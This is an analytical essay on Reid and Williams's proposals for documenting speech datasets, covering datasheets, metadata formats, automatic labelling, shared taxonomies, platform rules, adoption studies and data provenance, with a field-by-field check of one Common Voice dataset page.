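In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams propose a single format for describing speech datasets, software that labels existing recordings, shared categories for speakers and settings, and incentives to use all three. The March 2023 preprint also proposed training practitioners in data infrastructure, which the final paper leaves out. That training might have helped the Chef whose university kept shutting down his file server.

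### One format for speech datasets

An engineer who wants to combine speech datasets first has to find out what is in each one. Every creator arranges this information differently, so a single format would make it easier to find. Reid and Williams welcomed the augmented datasheet, which adds questions to the original datasheet, as a basis for such a format. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 178 studies and 220 speech datasets to design it.

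Many of the additions are about "linguistic subpopulations", groups of speakers who share a language, accent, dialect, variety or speech impairment. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues list some of the questions on a poster about the project. Creators explain how they chose the groups, whether they used standard definitions, and how the metadata identifies each group. They also give the number of hours, speakers and words, and how much of the speech has a transcript. Another question is whether the dataset's name describes its contents, which the name of Harbour Voices, the invented dataset from earlier, does poorly.

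The original datasheet covers whether people consented to the collection and use of their data. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues add a question about whether speakers agreed to the release of their metadata, and whether the metadata includes sensitive details such as a disability. Someone might agree to publish a recording of their voice but not the fact that they have had a stroke. Papakyriakopoulos outlines other questions in a 2023 summary, about the right to record, background noise, agreements with speakers, and how well the transcribers knew the dialects they were transcribing.

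Reid and Williams consider the augmented datasheet insufficient on its own because it relies on creators to reflect before or during collection. Judging by the gaps in the nine datasets, they think people write much of the documentation afterwards, if at all. The templates are also Word and LaTeX files for written answers, and a program can't reliably search for an answer like "mostly older speakers from Fife". A creator who used no standard definitions can truthfully answer "no" when the template asks about them, but that doesn't make the dataset any easier to combine with others.

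Croissant, a metadata format from 2024, addresses the first of these problems by storing facts about a dataset in fields that software can read. Its extension, Croissant-RAI, adds details relevant to responsible AI, such as who annotated the data, what instructions they had and what devices they used. Neither was in wide use soon after its release, and converting older datasets will take a lot of work. No one seems to have published a count of speech datasets that use either Croissant or the augmented datasheet.

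### Labelling old recordings with software

For existing datasets, Reid and Williams propose using classifiers to estimate each speaker's gender, age and accent. An engineer could then get a rough idea of who is speaking without listening to thousands of hours of audio. Reid and Williams cite a 2022 study in which Sánchez-Hevia and colleagues accurately predicted gender and age on Common Voice.

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating documentation because it would remove creators' opportunity to reflect. Reid and Williams suggest a "practical middle ground" in which creators reflect while they make a new dataset, and software helps with old datasets whose documentation is inadequate. This is sensible because the creators of an existing dataset can no longer reflect before making it. Reid and Williams accept that estimated labels will be less accurate and that accent classifiers can be misused.

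The loss of accuracy could be large for small groups. Suppose that 1% of the recordings in an old dataset are of Scottish speakers, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time for Scottish and non-Scottish speakers alike. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would correctly label 95 of the 100 Scottish ones, but it would also label 495 of the other 9,900 as Scottish. The documentation would put the share of Scottish speech at 5.9%, almost six times the true figure. Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the total:

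true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of Scottish recordings that the classifier gets right, and specificity is the share of all other recordings that it gets right. In this example, the corrected share of Scottish recordings is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%. But the correction doesn't show which of the 590 recordings are really Scottish, so an engineer still couldn't use them to test a recogniser. She would also need similar recordings with known accents to measure the error rates.

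Some facts are simply not in the audio. No classifier can work out whether a speaker consented, or why the creators chose these recordings.

Common Voice now uses a different mix of human and automatic documentation. In *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025*, the project said that users had asked for datasheets, and it invited language communities to write them. According to the project's *cv-datasheets* repository, volunteers submit text about their own language, a program adds current statistics at each release, and the result is included in the dataset as a README file. The statistics on age, gender and accent use what contributors reported about themselves, so nobody has to guess these details from their voices.

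### Shared categories

A single format would have limited value if one creator wrote "café" in the field for recording setting and another wrote "noisy". Reid and Williams therefore want common taxonomies, or agreed lists of categories. They single out three areas that lack them:

- a speaker's language background, including which languages they learned first and second
- subject matter, such as medicine, fast-food orders or industrial automation
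- recording setting, such as a café, a quiet office, a family home or a studio

With these, someone building a recogniser for a drive-through could search many datasets for food orders in noisy places. One participant in their interviews wanted each new speaker to provide the information on an easy form before recording.

Speech often fits more than one category, which makes it difficult to document. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues give Texan English as an example of an accent, but explain that it is also a dialect because dialects include differences in grammar and meaning. In her 2026 interview with State Library Victoria, Reid described Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes Kiswahili and English, sometimes in the same sentence. Documenting Sheng accurately requires a form that allows more than one language per recording.

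A taxonomy can allow for this by accepting several values. Reid gave a related example from Common Voice, which changed its platform to let Uyghur speakers use either of two scripts. She called it a small technical change, and it meant Mozilla didn't have to choose between parts of the community.

Progress on the three lists looks patchy. Common Voice's files now have a field for the topic of each sentence, although it may be blank. No shared list for language background or recording setting seems to have become standard across speech datasets since 2023.

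### Rules for journals and platforms

People tend to copy whatever format a popular dataset already uses, so Reid and Williams doubt that a better format will spread by itself. They suggest that journals could publish papers only if the datasets are properly documented, an idea they take from Bender and Friedman. They also suggest that platforms could refuse to host a dataset until its documentation is complete.

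In 2023, they noted that Hugging Face displayed datasheets but did not require them, and that many were blank. This seems largely unchanged. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications about documentation tools in *From Reflection to Repair*, and describe the site's dataset cards as something creators are allowed to add. The most popular datasets generally have a completed card, but the vast majority of datasets do not. Creators who fill in the cards write much more about the structure of the data than about its social or ethical context, which they often omit.

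Reid and Williams's example, Common Voice's incomplete datasheet on Hugging Face, is now out of date. Common Voice has been available only through Mozilla Data Collective since October 2025, according to a notice on a Hugging Face copy of the dataset.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires documentation with submissions, but Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues report that its completeness varied wildly in the conference's datasets track. Even with a rule that ensures people submit documentation, reviewers have to judge its quality.

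Mozilla Data Collective comes closest to what Reid and Williams proposed for platforms. Its guide for people who upload datasets by program, Mozilla Data Collective's *Programmatic Uploads*, lists the fields that a submission must include:

- a name and a long description
- the task, language code and file format
- the licence, restrictions and forbidden uses
- the name and email address of a contact
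- confirmation that the uploader has the right to submit the dataset and that the datasheet is accurate

A submission then goes to review before publication. The guide also has fields for intended use, ethical review, funder and creator, but these are not on the required list. It has no separate field for speakers or recording setting, so uploaders apparently don't have to say who is speaking, though they must state what people may not do with the data. A blank page from Mozilla Data Collective (2026) has the same layout, with one free-text box for any other details.

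A stricter list would take more work to complete. Large companies can pay someone to do it, but a volunteer group recording a small language may have nobody to spare. If the group gives up, engineers lose the dataset along with the documentation. To avoid this, the list could require answers but accept "unknown", as Bender and colleagues recommend for data statements.

### Do people use new templates?

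The review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues suggests that designing templates is much easier than getting people to use them. Of the 59 publications it reviews, 51 propose a tool and eight study tools in practice. Thirty-one of the proposed tools date from 2022 to 2024, but the review cites studies of practitioners that found adoption and standardisation were stagnant.

One possible reason is that designers seldom consult the people who will fill in the forms. Thirty of the 51 proposals do not mention involving users or other stakeholders in the design. Ten did involve them, but only two built what they learned into the tool. Reid and Williams did better than most by interviewing practitioners before making recommendations. But they have not published a template, so nobody can test whether consulting users helped.

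The forms also take time. According to one publication in the review, creating a template for FactSheets, a way of documenting AI systems, takes six to 24 hours. Some answers depend on records that the person filling in the form may not have, such as what the company paid its crowdworkers. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that institutions should take on more of this work instead of leaving it to individuals. Their argument fits the speech interviews, in which people made do with other teams' formats and whatever server space they could find.

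Designers have increasingly turned to automation. Of the 51 tools, 25 rely on manual input, 17 are partly automated and nine are fully automated. One tool can process an unfamiliar document in 50 to 60 seconds, but somebody still has to check the output. Automation may change what people record. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues criticise one shortened version of the datasheet for dropping the questions that prompt reflection without considering what would be lost.

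Reid and Williams cite a 2021 study by Boyd, which found that datasheets helped engineers notice ethical problems in training data. This supports giving documentation to the people who use a dataset, but it is weaker evidence that writing a datasheet makes creators collect better data, as Gebru and colleagues hope. Most of the original proposals for tools that encourage reflection included no evidence of the tools' effects.

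The review is a limited guide to the present. It covers only English-language publications, most of them collected in February 2025 and all published before Common Voice moved to Mozilla Data Collective. It also doesn't count how many datasets use each template, so it can't show how widely the augmented datasheet is used.

### The questionnaire and the thesis

Reid and Williams planned to check their findings from the 13 interviews by giving a questionnaire to a broader group. Reid advertised one on the forum of Mycroft, her former employer, in a post called *Help me with my PhD research on voice dataset documentation*. The questionnaire was open to anyone who worked with speech data, from people who contributed recordings to people who evaluated finished models.

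No results appear to have been published. If many of the answers came from that forum, they would probably over-represent open source developers, the people *Right the docs* calls Scavengers. One forum member also found that his ad blocker had blocked the survey, which may have put off some privacy-minded people.

Reid defended her thesis on 27 January 2026, with minor corrections still to make. In her announcement, she said it was about dataset documentation "as a leverage point for better speech technologies". A leverage point is a place in a system where a fairly small change can have a large effect. The thesis does not appear to be public, but according to *Right the docs*, documentation reduces bias only if it prompts engineers to act, for example by rebalancing the training data or fine-tuning the model.

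Before she finished, Reid told the ANU School of Cybernetics that her main conclusion was the need for "better standards of documenting speech data". She said cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, had taught her to look for the underlying causes of speech technology's failures instead of a simple chain of cause and effect. Looking for underlying causes is a good reason to study documentation, but it makes the claim about leverage harder to test, because money, model design and the choice of speakers also affect the result.

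### An Australian dataset page, field by field

As a small test of what has changed, the table compares the page for the Australian recordings in Mozilla Common Voice's tutorial dataset (January 2026) against the gaps that Reid and Williams found.

| Item | Datasets with it in 2023, out of nine | Australian page |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 8 | Fine-tuning recognisers on Australian pronunciation |
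| Why the creators chose these recordings | 8 | They filtered Common Voice version 24 by accent |
| Gender | 8 | A field for each recording, which may be blank; no totals |
| Persistent identifier | 3 | None shown |
| Accent | 2 | Six labels, without the number of speakers for each |
| Age | 1 | A field for each recording, which may be blank; no totals |
| Recording environment | 1 | No field |
| Language heritage | 0 | No field |
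| Statement of biases | 0 | None |
| Statement of limitations | 0 | A note that the recordings contain no Australian vocabulary |

The best improvement is the note on vocabulary. It is under intended use rather than its own heading, but an engineer will see it before she downloads anything. She would have to download the files to find out how many women or older people are in them.

Under ethical review, the page only links to Common Voice's main website, so a reader has to go there to find out what the speakers agreed to. The terms are also confusing, because the CC0 licence normally lets anyone copy and share a work, but the list of forbidden uses includes re-hosting and re-sharing. The platform may intend its own terms to override the licence, but this isn't explained on the page.

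A simple automatic check could have caught the impossible total length of 4.68 minutes. The files give each recording's length in milliseconds, so someone probably divided by 1,000 one time too many.

This is a small dataset made for a tutorial, so it is a poor guide to the whole platform. The full Common Voice datasheets have tables for age, gender and accent. But the page shows that a datasheet on the platform can still omit information, even though the platform's Head of AI and Machine Learning wrote her thesis about documentation.

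### Training data as a supply chain

In her 2026 interview with State Library Victoria, Reid argued that people should be able to trace training data the way they can trace the ingredients of a cup of coffee. A Melbourne café can say reasonably clearly where its beans, soy milk and water came from. She said the origins of the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral are much less clear. She wants to know where the data came from, what people did to it, who consented and who benefited.

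The Australian tutorial dataset shows how part of this could work. Each recording keeps its original row number from Common Voice and a code for the speaker. If someone found a problem with one person's recordings, an engineer could find them in both datasets. Removing their influence from a recogniser already trained on them would be much harder. The comparison with coffee is less helpful here, because a list of ingredients doesn't show how each recording affected the finished model.

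Tracing also depends on accurate records. Reid and Williams gave the wrong source for LJSpeech, even though they were experts examining its documentation. Food companies can back up their claims with inspections and certificates, whereas uploaders to Mozilla Data Collective confirm the accuracy of their own datasheets.

The platform also uses what Reid calls "slow consent", which requires people to consider a dataset's terms before downloading it instead of ticking a box without thinking. This may discourage misuse, but it concerns the downloader's consent. The dataset's creators still have to document whether the speakers agreed.

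Reid also sees a role for regulation. She pointed to AS 42001, a standard for managing AI, and said that much of it deals with where data comes from. She said Australia had considered stronger legislation that would have covered this, but settled for voluntary guardrails under which "no one can be sort of held to account". She called this a missed opportunity, and made clear that she was speaking for herself, not for Mozilla. Mozilla, her employer, could benefit from such a law, since it hosts datasets with documented terms and in March 2026 planned to let creators charge for them.

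California has gone further with a law that, as Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it, requires developers of generative AI to publish the general composition, provenance and processing of their training data when they release a model. From a general description, readers might learn that a speech model's recordings came from online videos, but not how many of the speakers were Scottish.
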